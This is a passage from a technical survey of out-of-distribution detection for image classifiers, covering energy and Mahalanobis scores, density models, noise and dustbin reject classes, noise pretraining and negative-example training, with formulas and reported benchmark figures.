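Any confidence threshold that accepts the dog also accepts the noise, but an energy threshold of 8 accepts only the dog. The logarithm of the confidence equals the largest logit minus the negative energy. Known images tend to have high values of both, so the subtraction removes much of what would distinguish them from unfamiliar inputs. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

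On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 over six sets of photographs and textures from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and the AUROC on textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

It is less clear why the score works. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of known images because it raises the logit of the correct label, which dominates the sum. But adding the same constant to all of an image's logits does not change the training loss, so the loss does not fix their overall level, even though trained networks tend to produce a useful one.

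An energy threshold rejects noise only if the noise produces small logits, because negative energy is never less than the largest logit. An image of static with logits of 12, 0 and 0 would score 12, higher than the dog, and the threshold would accept it. If class scores keep growing with distance from the training images, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, then energy also gives high scores to inputs far from the training data, which is the problem it was meant to fix.

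### Distances between features

Other detectors ignore the logits and look at the features that feed the last layer. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class over the training pictures, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around these averages. The score of an image with features f(x) is its negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

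M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance scales distance by the usual spread in each direction. A shift of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction where known pictures have a standard deviation of 2, and 400 where the standard deviation is 0.1. Static that activates an unusual combination of features would get a very low score even if its logits looked ordinary.

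Lee and colleagues also nudge the input as ODIN does and combine the scores of several layers, with weights they fit on validation samples. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, these additions cut FPR95 from 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score to 3.6%. FPR95 was 67.5% for confidence and 13.5% for ODIN.

Their justification is that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the best classifier has the softmax form. The converse does not hold, since a softmax classifier's features can have any distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features and found that they were not Gaussian. The class structure may not matter much either. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports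 that a version of the method without class information detects unfamiliar images about as well.

Sun and colleagues drop the assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. They scale every feature vector to length one, store those of the training pictures, and score a new image by its distance to the k-th nearest stored vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. They reject the image if this distance is too large. Because of the scaling, only the direction of the features affects the score. Static cannot pass just by producing very large features, as it can with the energy score, but it will pass if its features point in the same direction as those of, say, frogs.

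They compared the five scores on one CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. The figures are FPR95.

| Score | House numbers | Textures | Scenes (Places365) | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 59.7% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 53.8% | 55.6% | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 55.2% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2% | 23.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0% | 26.7% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

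ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis have almost the same average, but their results on individual sets differ greatly. Mahalanobis distance was by far the best score on house numbers and by far the worst on scenes, so a score's result on one set did not reliably predict its result on the other. None of the five sets was noise. A different training method, which pulls the features of each class together, lowered the nearest-neighbour average to 11.1%, so the quality of the features matters at least as much as the choice of score.

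### Two detectors from 2026

In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured curvature, which is how sharply a network's loss bends when its weights change. They sorted unfamiliar images into near sets, which show objects like the known ones, and far sets, which for CIFAR networks contain digits, textures and scenes. In the direction of greatest bending, the curvature of a CIFAR-10 network was 203 for known images, 1,228 for near sets and 3,417 for far sets. For a CIFAR-100 network, the figures were 317, 682 and 2,348. The total curvature over all directions hardly distinguished near sets from far sets on CIFAR-100.

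Computing this for every image would be slow, so their detector, FOLD, uses a faster substitute. It calculates the curvature of the negative energy with respect to the logits, then uses the last layer's weights to convert it to feature space. The total curvature in the logits is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so it depends only on the softmax output. It is 0.49 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and 0.013 for logits of 10, 5 and 0. A noise image classified with very high confidence would therefore look flat, just like a known image. FOLD partly normalises the length of the features before the calculation, which should counteract this by shrinking large logits. An automatic version sets the normalisation strength by masking logits of known images to imitate unfamiliar ones, so it needs no outside data. Park and colleagues report an average improvement over earlier methods of 1.63% in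 AUROC and 2.30% in FPR95, which is small compared with the differences between test sets in the table above.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) propose BBAS, a compromise between the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. They argue that the Mahalanobis score assumes too much about the shape of the features and can fail even on simple synthetic tests, while the nearest-neighbour score requires storing training features. BBAS divides each class's training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest values of many measurements taken inside the network for each cluster. For each filter in the convolutional layers it monitors, these measurements are the share of positions with a positive response, the smallest response and the largest response. A new image's score is the number of measurements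 outside the recorded ranges for the best-fitting cluster of the predicted class.

This should work well on static, because an early-layer filter that responds to a few edges in a photograph may respond all over a noise image and leave its usual range. Yahiaoui and colleagues report robust separation on standard image benchmarks. However, an image can have every measurement within range, in a combination that no training picture had, and still receive a perfect score of zero. Splitting the classes into clusters narrows the ranges but still allows such combinations.

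### Why house numbers looked more likely than animals

All these scores reuse a classifier that learned only to tell classes apart. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that models of the density p(x) could help reject inputs outside the training data. By 2018, such models could handle small colour photographs, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

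Their main model, Glow, is an invertible network f that maps each picture to a point z in a space with a simple Gaussian density. The density of a picture is the density at that point, corrected for how much the mapping stretches space around the picture:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 pictures 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number's density was roughly 2^3300 times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 picture. A detector that rejected low-density images would therefore reject CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles before the house numbers.

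The effect also appeared in two other kinds of density model, and when models were trained on clothing images and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. Nalisnick and colleagues at first suspected the stretching term, which was higher for house numbers. But when they built a Glow whose stretching was the same for every picture, it still assigned house numbers a higher density.

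Their explanation is based on variance, and a one-dimensional example shows how it works. If a Gaussian is fitted to data with mean 0 and variance 1, the average log density of new data with the same mean and variance v is a constant minus v/2. The subtracted term is 0.5 for the original data, 0.125 for data with variance 0.25, and 0 for a set of identical zeros. Data concentrated near the mean therefore have a higher average log density than the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log density of their constant-stretch Glow to second order and found the same relation in every colour channel. Images of house numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but a smaller variance, so they "sit inside" the training data.

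The approximation is crude, but its predictions held. Reducing the colour and contrast of images towards mid-grey raised their likelihood, and images of a single constant colour scored best, at 0.589 bits. By the same reasoning, static whose pixels vary more than those of photographs should get a low density, and a threshold on p(x) should reject it. A density model may well reject static, as Nguyen and colleagues wanted, but still accept a blank grey square because it assigns that image the highest likelihood.

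### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reply that the density reflects both general background statistics and patterns specific to the known classes. They used PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from those before it and adds up the log probabilities. When they trained it on clothing images, an image's density had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, so they received higher densities than images of clothes.

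Their remedy is to train a second model on corrupted copies of the training pictures. Each pixel has a probability μ, often between 0.1 and 0.2, of changing to a random other value. This destroys much of the shape of a shirt or a shoe but leaves the general statistics largely intact. The detection score is the log of the ratio of the two densities:

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

where θ is the ordinary model and θ₀ the background model. If both predict a black margin equally well, the margin cancels. What remains is how much better the ordinary model predicts the parts with recognisable structure. Static should score low, since the ordinary model has no advantage in predicting random pixels and the background model has at least met some.

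The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 with clothing as the known data and digits as the unfamiliar data, and from 0.095 to 0.93 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. On fragments of bacterial DNA, where known and unknown species are closely related, the gain was much smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) repeated the method on images and got slightly lower figures, possibly because it used a simpler network.

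Ren and colleagues did use unfamiliar images to choose μ, though from a different set than the one they tested on. For CIFAR-10, they used greyscale versions of the dataset's own images. They suggest that simulated images can be used when no other unfamiliar images are available.

They also tried the corrupted clothing images as direct negative examples. Plain confidence separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.734. A classifier with an extra class for corrupted images reached 0.877, and one trained to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes for those images reached 0.904. But a network trained only to separate clean clothing from corrupted clothing scored 0.455, slightly worse than chance, presumably because it had learned to recognise corruption and the digits were clean.

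### A separate model for each class

Schott and colleagues built density estimation into the classifier in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). Their analysis-by-synthesis model has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. Each autoencoder is a network that learns to generate pictures of its digit and can estimate how likely a given picture is. To classify an image, the system searches each of the ten autoencoders for the version of its digit that best explains the image, then compares the resulting likelihoods.

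Comparing the class likelihoods alone would bring back the softmax problem. If two classes had likelihoods of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, normalising them would give the first a probability of 99.9%, although the picture is unlikely under both. Schott and colleagues therefore add a constant η to the calculation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes η as a way to push unrecognisable images towards equal probabilities for all classes. If η = 0.01 were added to each likelihood in this example, both probabilities would be almost exactly 50%. A readable digit, whose likelihood under one model is far larger than η, still gets a confident label. The classifier can thus have low confidence in every class without training on negative examples, and Schott and colleagues report that it makes no high-confidence predictions away from the data.

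The method has not worked well beyond digits. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of test pictures correctly, and every added class needs another model and another search. The constant helps only if unfamiliar pictures have low likelihoods under every class, and better engineering might not ensure this. The variational autoencoders that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers higher likelihoods than the training pictures.

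## 2017 onwards: random noise as a training signal

Designers can train a network to reject random noise by showing it noise during training. A program can generate as much noise as needed, so nobody has to collect or label examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, but noise altered by a single gradient step still fooled it. It remained unclear whether training on noise could help a network handle other inputs. Some researchers trained networks to assign noise to a reject class, while others used noise to lower a network's confidence before training it on real images.

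### The loss with one more class

A classifier with K known classes and a reject class has K + 1 logits, and softmax turns them into K + 1 probabilities, p_1 to p_{K+1}. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct output. For a known image x with label y, and for a noise image n, the losses are:

L(x, y) = −log p_y(x)

L(n) = −log p_{K+1}(n)

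The derivative of either loss with respect to a logit z_k is p_k − t_k, where the target t_k is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others. If a noise image has logits of 6, 2 and 2 for three known classes and 0 for the reject class, the reject class gets a probability of 0.002 and the loss is 6.04. The derivatives are 0.96 for the first class, 0.02 for each of the other two known classes and −0.998 for the reject class. A training step therefore raises the reject logit and lowers the others, mainly that of the first class. If the reject logit reaches 10 while the others stay the same, the reject probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. All the derivatives are then close to zero, so this image has almost no further effect on the weights.

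Training on known images does the opposite and lowers the reject logit relative to the correct one, because any probability given to the reject class is lost to the correct label. The loss therefore sets the level of the known logits relative to the reject logit, whereas ordinary softmax training leaves their overall level free. But the loss has no term for any other kind of input, so how the network treats a fooling image or an unfamiliar object depends on which features it happened to use to distinguish noise from the known classes.

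### A class full of static

Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, added a random-noise class to a CIFAR-10 classifier so that it would not have to assign every input to a known class. They retrained the classifier on twelve subsets of the training images, chosen by how confidently an earlier copy of the network had classified them, rightly or wrongly. They trained on each subset with and without the noise class, and averaged the results of fifty runs each time. The noise class contained five times as many images as the real training data, all of them uniform static.

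The extra class raised accuracy on real test pictures for eleven of the twelve subsets and lowered it by 0.25 percentage points for the other. The gains were 1.66 to 3.70 points for the smallest subsets and 0.24 to 1.40 points for the largest. Gaussian noise also helped if its standard deviation was large enough, but using a hundred times as many noise images as real ones did little except lengthen training. Fan and Yezzi call the improvement marginal. They suggest that the noise marks out regions where no real pictures lie, which pushes the boundaries of each class closer to its centre.

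The networks rarely classified real pictures as noise. Out of 10,000 test pictures, they put an average of between 0.14 and 5.36 in the noise class, depending on the subset. Fan and Yezzi tested only on real pictures, so their experiment measures how the noise class affects accuracy, but not how much noise the networks reject.

### Why static is easy to reject

The near absence of confusion suggests that the task was very easy. A short calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, illustrates how easy it could be.

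Suppose that the pixels of an image have variance s and that neighbouring pixels have correlation ρ. The difference between two neighbours then has variance

Var(x_1 − x_2) = 2s(1 − ρ)

In white noise, neighbouring pixels are independent, so their correlation ρ is 0 and the variance of their difference is 2s, where s is the variance of each pixel. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are usually similar. If ρ = 0.95, the variance of the difference is 0.1s, twenty times smaller.

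A convolutional filter with weights of 1 and −1 on two neighbouring pixels computes their difference at 992 positions in a 32-by-32 greyscale image. For Gaussian static with pixel variance s, the squared difference averages 2s over the image, with a standard deviation of about 0.11s. A threshold at s is nine standard deviations below that average, so practically every static image exceeds it. A photograph's average squared difference would have to be ten times its usual value to exceed it. Ordinary layers don't square their inputs, but two filters of opposite sign can measure the size of the difference just as well.

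The same filter accepts other kinds of noise. One example is a large static image in which each pixel has been replaced with the average of the 20-by-20 block around it. Neighbouring blocks share 380 of their 400 values, so neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95. If the contrast is then raised until the variance is s again, the differences between neighbouring pixels have variance 0.1s, exactly as in the photograph. The filter would accept this image, though a person would see only meaningless blotches. It would also accept unblurred static with a twentieth of the original variance.

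A network that relied on this filter would have almost no loss on its noise class, and so almost no gradient pushing it towards a better rule. The calculation shows only that such a shortcut exists, and a trained network may also use other features.

Fan and Yezzi had little success with one obvious remedy, putting more kinds of meaningless image in the class. When they made neighbouring pixels in the noise more correlated, the gain in accuracy shrank. Accuracy fell when they mixed Gaussian noise of various means, standard deviations and correlations, and also when they used images of a single solid colour.

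In the illustration, a solid colour has differences of zero, so photographs lie between solid colours and static, and one threshold cannot separate them from both. Fan and Yezzi explain the difficulty geometrically. Three numbers determine a solid colour, but solid-colour images extend across the whole 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-size pictures, and a boundary around such a thin set is hard to draw. Mixed noise forms several separate clusters, but networks tend to gather each class into one connected region.

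### NULL labels for altered pictures

Negative examples closer to real pictures should force the network to use finer features. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) filled their extra class, called NULL, with adversarially altered copies of the training pictures. They wanted to protect online classifiers whose weights an attacker cannot see. The attacker can train a substitute network, make adversarial examples against it and send them to the online classifier, which often makes the same mistakes. With a substitute trained on only 100 digits, they made an ordinary MNIST network give a label of their choice 66% of the time when they altered images by 10% of the maximum possible amount, and 78% of the time when they altered them by 20%.

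A rule that sent every altered picture to NULL would also reject genuine pictures that differed slightly from the training set. Hosseini and colleagues therefore make the NULL target depend on the size of the change, in three steps:

1. They train the network briefly on clean pictures.
2. They attack it by changing one pixel at a time until the label changes. If a share f(ε) of the validation pictures change label after alterations to less than a fraction ε of their pixels, f(ε) becomes the NULL target for pictures altered by that amount.
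3. They continue training on a mixture of clean and altered pictures, making the altered ones afresh against the current network.

The target for an altered picture with true label y is:

t_NULL = f(ε)

t_y = q(1 − f(ε))

t_k = (1 − q)(1 − f(ε)) / (K − 1) for every other class k

The constant q is below 1, which keeps the network from becoming overconfident even on clean images. Hosseini and colleagues set it to 0.9 for MNIST and 0.6 for a German traffic sign dataset. With ten classes, q = 0.9 and f(ε) = 0.6, the target is 0.60 for NULL, 0.36 for the true label and 0.004 for each of the other nine. The target shifts from the true label to NULL as a digit goes from barely to heavily altered. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training later used a similar graded target without an extra class.

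The attack used in training optimises images to make the network assign equal probabilities to the real classes and zero to NULL. Learning to reject these images is much harder than learning to reject random noise.

The defended network scored 99.46% on clean MNIST digits, against 99.35% for an ordinary one. On the traffic signs it scored 97.37%, against 97.77%. None of the transferred attacks succeeded on MNIST. On traffic signs, the success rate was near zero for attacks that changed a few pixels, as in training. It was below 10% for attacks that changed every pixel slightly, a type the network had not trained on. The network usually still chose the correct label after small changes and chose NULL after large ones, so the remaining errors came from medium-sized changes.

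These tests were only partly adaptive. In one setting, the attacker could query the defended network and train a substitute that also had a NULL output. This helped little, because most queries returned NULL and revealed little about the boundaries between the real classes. Hosseini and colleagues never gave an attacker the defended network's weights, which would have let the attacker lower the NULL logit directly, as the training procedure does.

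### The dustbin class

Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, compared several sets of training images for the extra class, which they call a dustbin: adversarial examples from one attack, photographs of other objects, blends of two known pictures, and the photographs and blends together. They made each blend by averaging a picture, pixel by pixel, with the picture from a different class that was nearest to it in the network's feature space.

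*Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same method, explains the choice of blends. An adversarial example contains features of the original object's class and fainter features of the class that the network wrongly names. An even blend also contains features of two classes and takes far less computation to make. Uneven blends look too much like real pictures, so training on them lowers accuracy.

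The table shows the share of images that a CIFAR-10 network put in its dustbin. The photographs came from CIFAR-100, excluding categories that overlap with CIFAR-10. All the attacks targeted a separately trained network. DeepFool looks for a very small change that crosses the nearest class boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that produces a wrong label by a chosen margin.

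| Contents of the dustbin | Real CIFAR-10 pictures | CIFAR-100 objects | One gradient step | Repeated gradient steps | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated-step adversarial examples | 0.1% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 14.1% | 1.5% |
| Photographs | 5.7% | 95.4% | 36.8% | 12.9% | 33.2% | 18.5% |
| Blends | 1.6% | 5.0% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| Photographs and blends | 8.7% | 96.2% | 45.1% | 24.8% | 40.3% | 39.5% |

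The network trained on one attack rejected every example of that attack and of its single-step variant, but only 1.5% of the Carlini–Wagner examples and less than 1% of the unfamiliar objects. It had apparently learned to recognise only one kind of alteration. Training on photographs gave broader but weaker protection against attacks. Training on blends alone had little effect, but adding them to the photographs more than doubled the rejection rate for Carlini–Wagner examples.

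The dustbin network rejected some attacked pictures and gave many others their correct label. With photographs and blends, it mislabeled between 17% and 25% of the pictures from each attack, compared with between 43% and 64% for an ordinary network. It also rejected 8.7% of clean pictures, which reduced accuracy on them from 90.5% to 86.7% and wrong answers from 9.5% to 4.6%. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong label is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a missing one.

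A dustbin filled only with blends rejected 78% of DeepFool examples on MNIST, compared with 5% on CIFAR-10. A blend of two digits is visibly two overlapping digits, while a blend of two small animal photographs may look like another blurry animal.

A dustbin class that rejected nearly every image from one unseen dataset could still fail on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network with a dustbin class of ImageNet photographs and blended images. The network rejected 99.99% of images from an unseen dataset of scenes but only 16% from an unseen dataset of house numbers.

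Their rule for choosing negative images is that an ordinary network should misclassify them evenly over all the known classes, so that they cover the regions belonging to every class. Images of house numbers did badly on this test for CIFAR-10, because the network assigned most of them to five of the ten classes. Gaussian static probably does worse. Among the errors that Goodfellow and colleagues counted on CIFAR-10, static was never classified as an airplane, so the network might learn little from a class of static about the regions it assigns to airplanes.

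None of the attacks in the table was adaptive, since the attacker did not know about the dustbin. Transferred attacks can also be weak. In the earlier paper, an ordinary MNIST network correctly labeled 97% of Carlini–Wagner examples made with the attack's default margin, but only 22% of those made with the larger margin that Abbasi and colleagues chose to help the examples transfer.

Abbasi and colleagues did use the dustbin network's own weights in one test. They moved clean pictures in the directions given by several attacks and counted how often the pictures reached the dustbin and how often they reached a wrong class. The pictures reached the dustbin more often, so the researchers concluded that an attacker would need more steps or larger changes. But an adaptive attacker whose first attempt led to the dustbin would steer around it, and they did not measure how often this would succeed.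 The earlier paper concedes that an attacker who knows the details of a rejection method can break it easily.

### Noise before the data

A network can also train on noise without an extra class. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) train a network on noise first and then on real images. They took the idea from the developing brain, where neurons fire spontaneously before the senses receive any input.

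In the first stage, every pixel value comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label is picked at random from the ten classes. The pixels and label are redrawn at every step, so the network has nothing to memorise. Its accuracy stays at 10%, but its loss falls.

The loss falls because random labels have a definite best response. Suppose the network gives a noise image the probabilities p_1, …, p_K. Each label comes up with probability 1/K, whatever the image, so the expected cross-entropy loss is:

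E[L] = −(1/K) · (log p_1 + … + log p_K)

The derivative of this expected loss with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − 1/K, which is zero for every class only when every probability equals 1/K. Because the loss is convex in the logits, this is the minimum. On average, random labels therefore act like a single target that gives every class equal probability. With ten classes, the minimum expected loss is log 10, or 2.30. A network that gave one class a probability of 0.9 and divided the rest equally among the others would have an expected loss of 4.06. Squared error has the same optimum, because the average of the random labels is also 1/K for each class.

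An untrained network is far from this optimum because its random initial weights already favour some classes. Cheon and Paik found that the confidence of such networks on noise was well above 10%. After noise training, it was close to 10%, with no measurable preference for any class. Confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers also moved towards 10%, although the network had not trained on either.

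This is an easy transfer from noise to real pictures, because a network could solve the noise task perfectly by ignoring its input and always giving every class a probability of 0.1. The harder question is whether any of the effect survives training on real labels, without noise to maintain it.

### What remained after training on pictures

Cheon and Paik were mainly interested in calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. They measured the expected calibration error by sorting N test predictions into ten bins by confidence:

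ECE = Σ_m (B_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here B_m is the number of predictions in bin m, acc_m is the share of them that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, and another holds the remaining 40, with both equal to 0.6. The error is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

They trained networks of two to six layers on between 500 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Noise pretraining lowered the calibration error for every combination of depth and dataset size they tried. The reduction was largest for deep networks trained on little data, which were the most overconfident without it. For six-layer networks trained on 4,000 pictures, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

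The pretrained networks also reached higher accuracy, which might have explained their better calibration. Cheon and Paik therefore compared networks with and without pretraining at equal accuracy, and the pretrained ones were still better calibrated.

A network could be perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10 and still label static a frog with 99% confidence. Cheon and Paik therefore also showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. The pretrained networks had lower confidence on these photographs, and confidence alone separated the two datasets with a significantly higher AUROC. Lowering every image's confidence in the same way would have left the AUROC unchanged, so pretraining must have changed how the house numbers ranked against the CIFAR-10 images.

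The AUROC comparison used ten networks of each kind and gave a P value below 0.001. For that test, a value this small means that a pretrained network beat an ordinary one in at least 90% of the possible pairings. The effect is therefore consistent, but the P value doesn't measure its size. The test used only one unfamiliar dataset, and detectors that do well on house numbers can do badly on scenes.

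The networks were small and fully connected, with 256 units in each hidden layer, and they trained on only part of CIFAR-10. Cheon and Paik acknowledge not testing the method on standard benchmarks or in real applications. They expect it to work for any model that outputs probabilities, because the argument about random labels does not depend on the architecture. But that argument covers only the noise stage and does not establish how much of the effect would survive long training of a large convolutional network on a million photographs.

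It is also unclear how much the noise itself contributes. Setting the last layer's weights and biases to zero would give every class a probability of 0.1 for every input, without any pretraining. The preprint compares noise-pretrained networks with conventionally initialised ones, which start out overconfident. Comparing them with networks whose last layer starts at zero would show whether training on noise does more than lower the starting confidence.

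*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work online in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. KAIST's press release, *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"*, describes the noise stage as a brief warm-up and suggests using it to initialise nearly all deep learning models. It also links overconfidence at initialisation to the false statements that generative models produce. The preprint's experiments on small image classifiers don't test either idea.

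### A noise curriculum for a finished network

Pretraining comes before all other training, so it can't help someone who already has a trained classifier. *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and attaches a small second model, GUIDE, which learns to estimate uncertainty. A calibration stage first identifies the classifier's most important internal features. GUIDE then uses these features to build a curriculum, a planned sequence of training examples, in which it learns from noise when to be uncertain and by how much.

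GUIDE uses evidential learning, in which a model typically estimates an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class. In the common formulation, the probability of class k and the overall uncertainty u are:

p_k = (e_k + 1) / S

u = K / S

where S is the total evidence plus K. With ten classes and no evidence, every probability is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 1. With 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, that class has a probability of 0.91 and the uncertainty is 0.1. Unlike softmax, this formula distinguishes between strong evidence for two classes and no evidence for either. With 45 units for each of two classes, the uncertainty is still only 0.1, although neither class has a probability above 0.46.

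Noise is a natural source of examples for which the evidence should be low. Unlike a single noise class, a graded sequence can include inputs between a clear picture and pure static, for which the classifier should be partly uncertain. Hosseini and colleagues' NULL targets also rise gradually, but their method requires training the classifier itself. Barker and colleagues report that GUIDE improves the detection of out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial attacks while preserving performance on the known classes.

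## 2018 onwards: real images as negative examples

A network can learn to reject static without learning much about anything else, because static is easy to tell from photographs. From late 2017, researchers looked for negative examples that were more like the known classes. Some trained a second network to generate them, and others used large collections of real photographs. Most also dropped the reject class and trained the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes when given a negative example.

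### An even spread as the target

The group behind the Mahalanobis score had worked on this a year earlier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed what they call the confidence loss:

L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ p(x))]

The first term is the ordinary loss on known images. The second, weighted by β, is the average of KL(U ‖ p) over the negative examples. KL(U ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution U to the network's output p. It is zero when all K classes get a probability of 1/K, and it grows as the output becomes less even. With ten classes, it is 1.76 if one class gets 0.9 and the other nine share the rest equally.

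Lee and colleagues tested this loss on two datasets, using each as negative examples for the other. The table shows FPR95 for plain confidence with ordinary training and with the confidence loss.

| Test images | Known: house numbers. Negatives: CIFAR-10 | Known: CIFAR-10. Negatives: house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The negatives' own dataset | 52.6% → 0.1% | 86.3% → 0.2% |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 51.0% → 0.0% | 86.4% → 90.1% |
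| Scenes | 53.7% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 89.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.9% → 0.0% | 97.2% → 96.7% |

After training with pictures of animals and vehicles as negative examples, the house-number classifier rejected all the unfamiliar images in the test, including Gaussian noise. The CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with house numbers as negative examples and learned to reject almost nothing else. So real negative examples can fail in the same way as static if they differ from the known classes in an obvious way that other unfamiliar images don't share.

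### Generated images at the edge of the known classes

Lee and colleagues used a simple experiment to argue that negative examples should lie close to the known data. They drew two classes of points from two Gaussian distributions in a 100-by-100 square, and trained a small network with 100 negative points. When the negative points came from the whole square, the network was still overconfident in places near the known classes. When they came from a central 40-by-40 square, the network was confident only around the known points, even though it had no negative examples further out.

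More points would have fixed the first case, but this would not work for images. Shrinking the sides of the square from 100 to 40 reduces its area by a factor of 6.25. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-size image, the same change would reduce the volume by a factor of about 10^1222, so no sample could fill the larger region.

To get negative examples near the known images, they modified a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of a generator G, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is a real training picture. In ordinary GAN training, the generator's images become harder and harder for the discriminator to tell from real ones. Lee and colleagues added a term that depends on the classifier:

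min over G, max over D of: β · E_G[KL(U ‖ p(x))] + E_in[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

The added term is small when the classifier is unsure about the generated images, while the other two terms train the generator to make images that resemble the training pictures. Images on the edge of the known data are a compromise between the two. Training alternates between the networks, so the classifier learns to be unsure about the current images and the generator then adjusts to the new classifier.

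In a test with two clusters of points, an ordinary GAN produced points in the dense middle of the clusters, while the modified GAN produced points around their edges. On MNIST, the modified GAN still produced some images that looked like digits, so training a classifier to be unsure about them would make it less confident on legible digits.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data, joint training reduced FPR95 on scenes from 86.0% to 60.9%, whereas training with real house numbers as negative examples had raised it to 89.5%. With house numbers as the known data, joint training reduced it from 53.7% to 1.1%, slightly worse than the 0.0% achieved with real CIFAR-10 pictures. Joint training uses no real negative examples, but the method still depended on examples of what it would have to reject, because Lee and colleagues chose β and other settings separately for each test dataset, using 1,000 of its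 images.

### Letters as negative examples for digits

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, compared an even spread with a reject class. They object that a reject class forces the network to gather all unfamiliar inputs into one region of feature space, even though some of them resemble one known class and some another. Their entropic open-set loss for a negative example is:

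L(x) = −(1/K) · (log p_1 + … + log p_K)

This equals the divergence that Lee and colleagues used plus log K. Since log K is a constant, the two have the same gradient.

Dhamija and colleagues also noticed that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors. In an ordinary digit network, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for unfamiliar images. Their objectosphere loss exaggerates this difference by adding a penalty on the length of the feature vector F(x):

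λ · max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)² for a known image

λ · ‖F(x)‖² for a negative example

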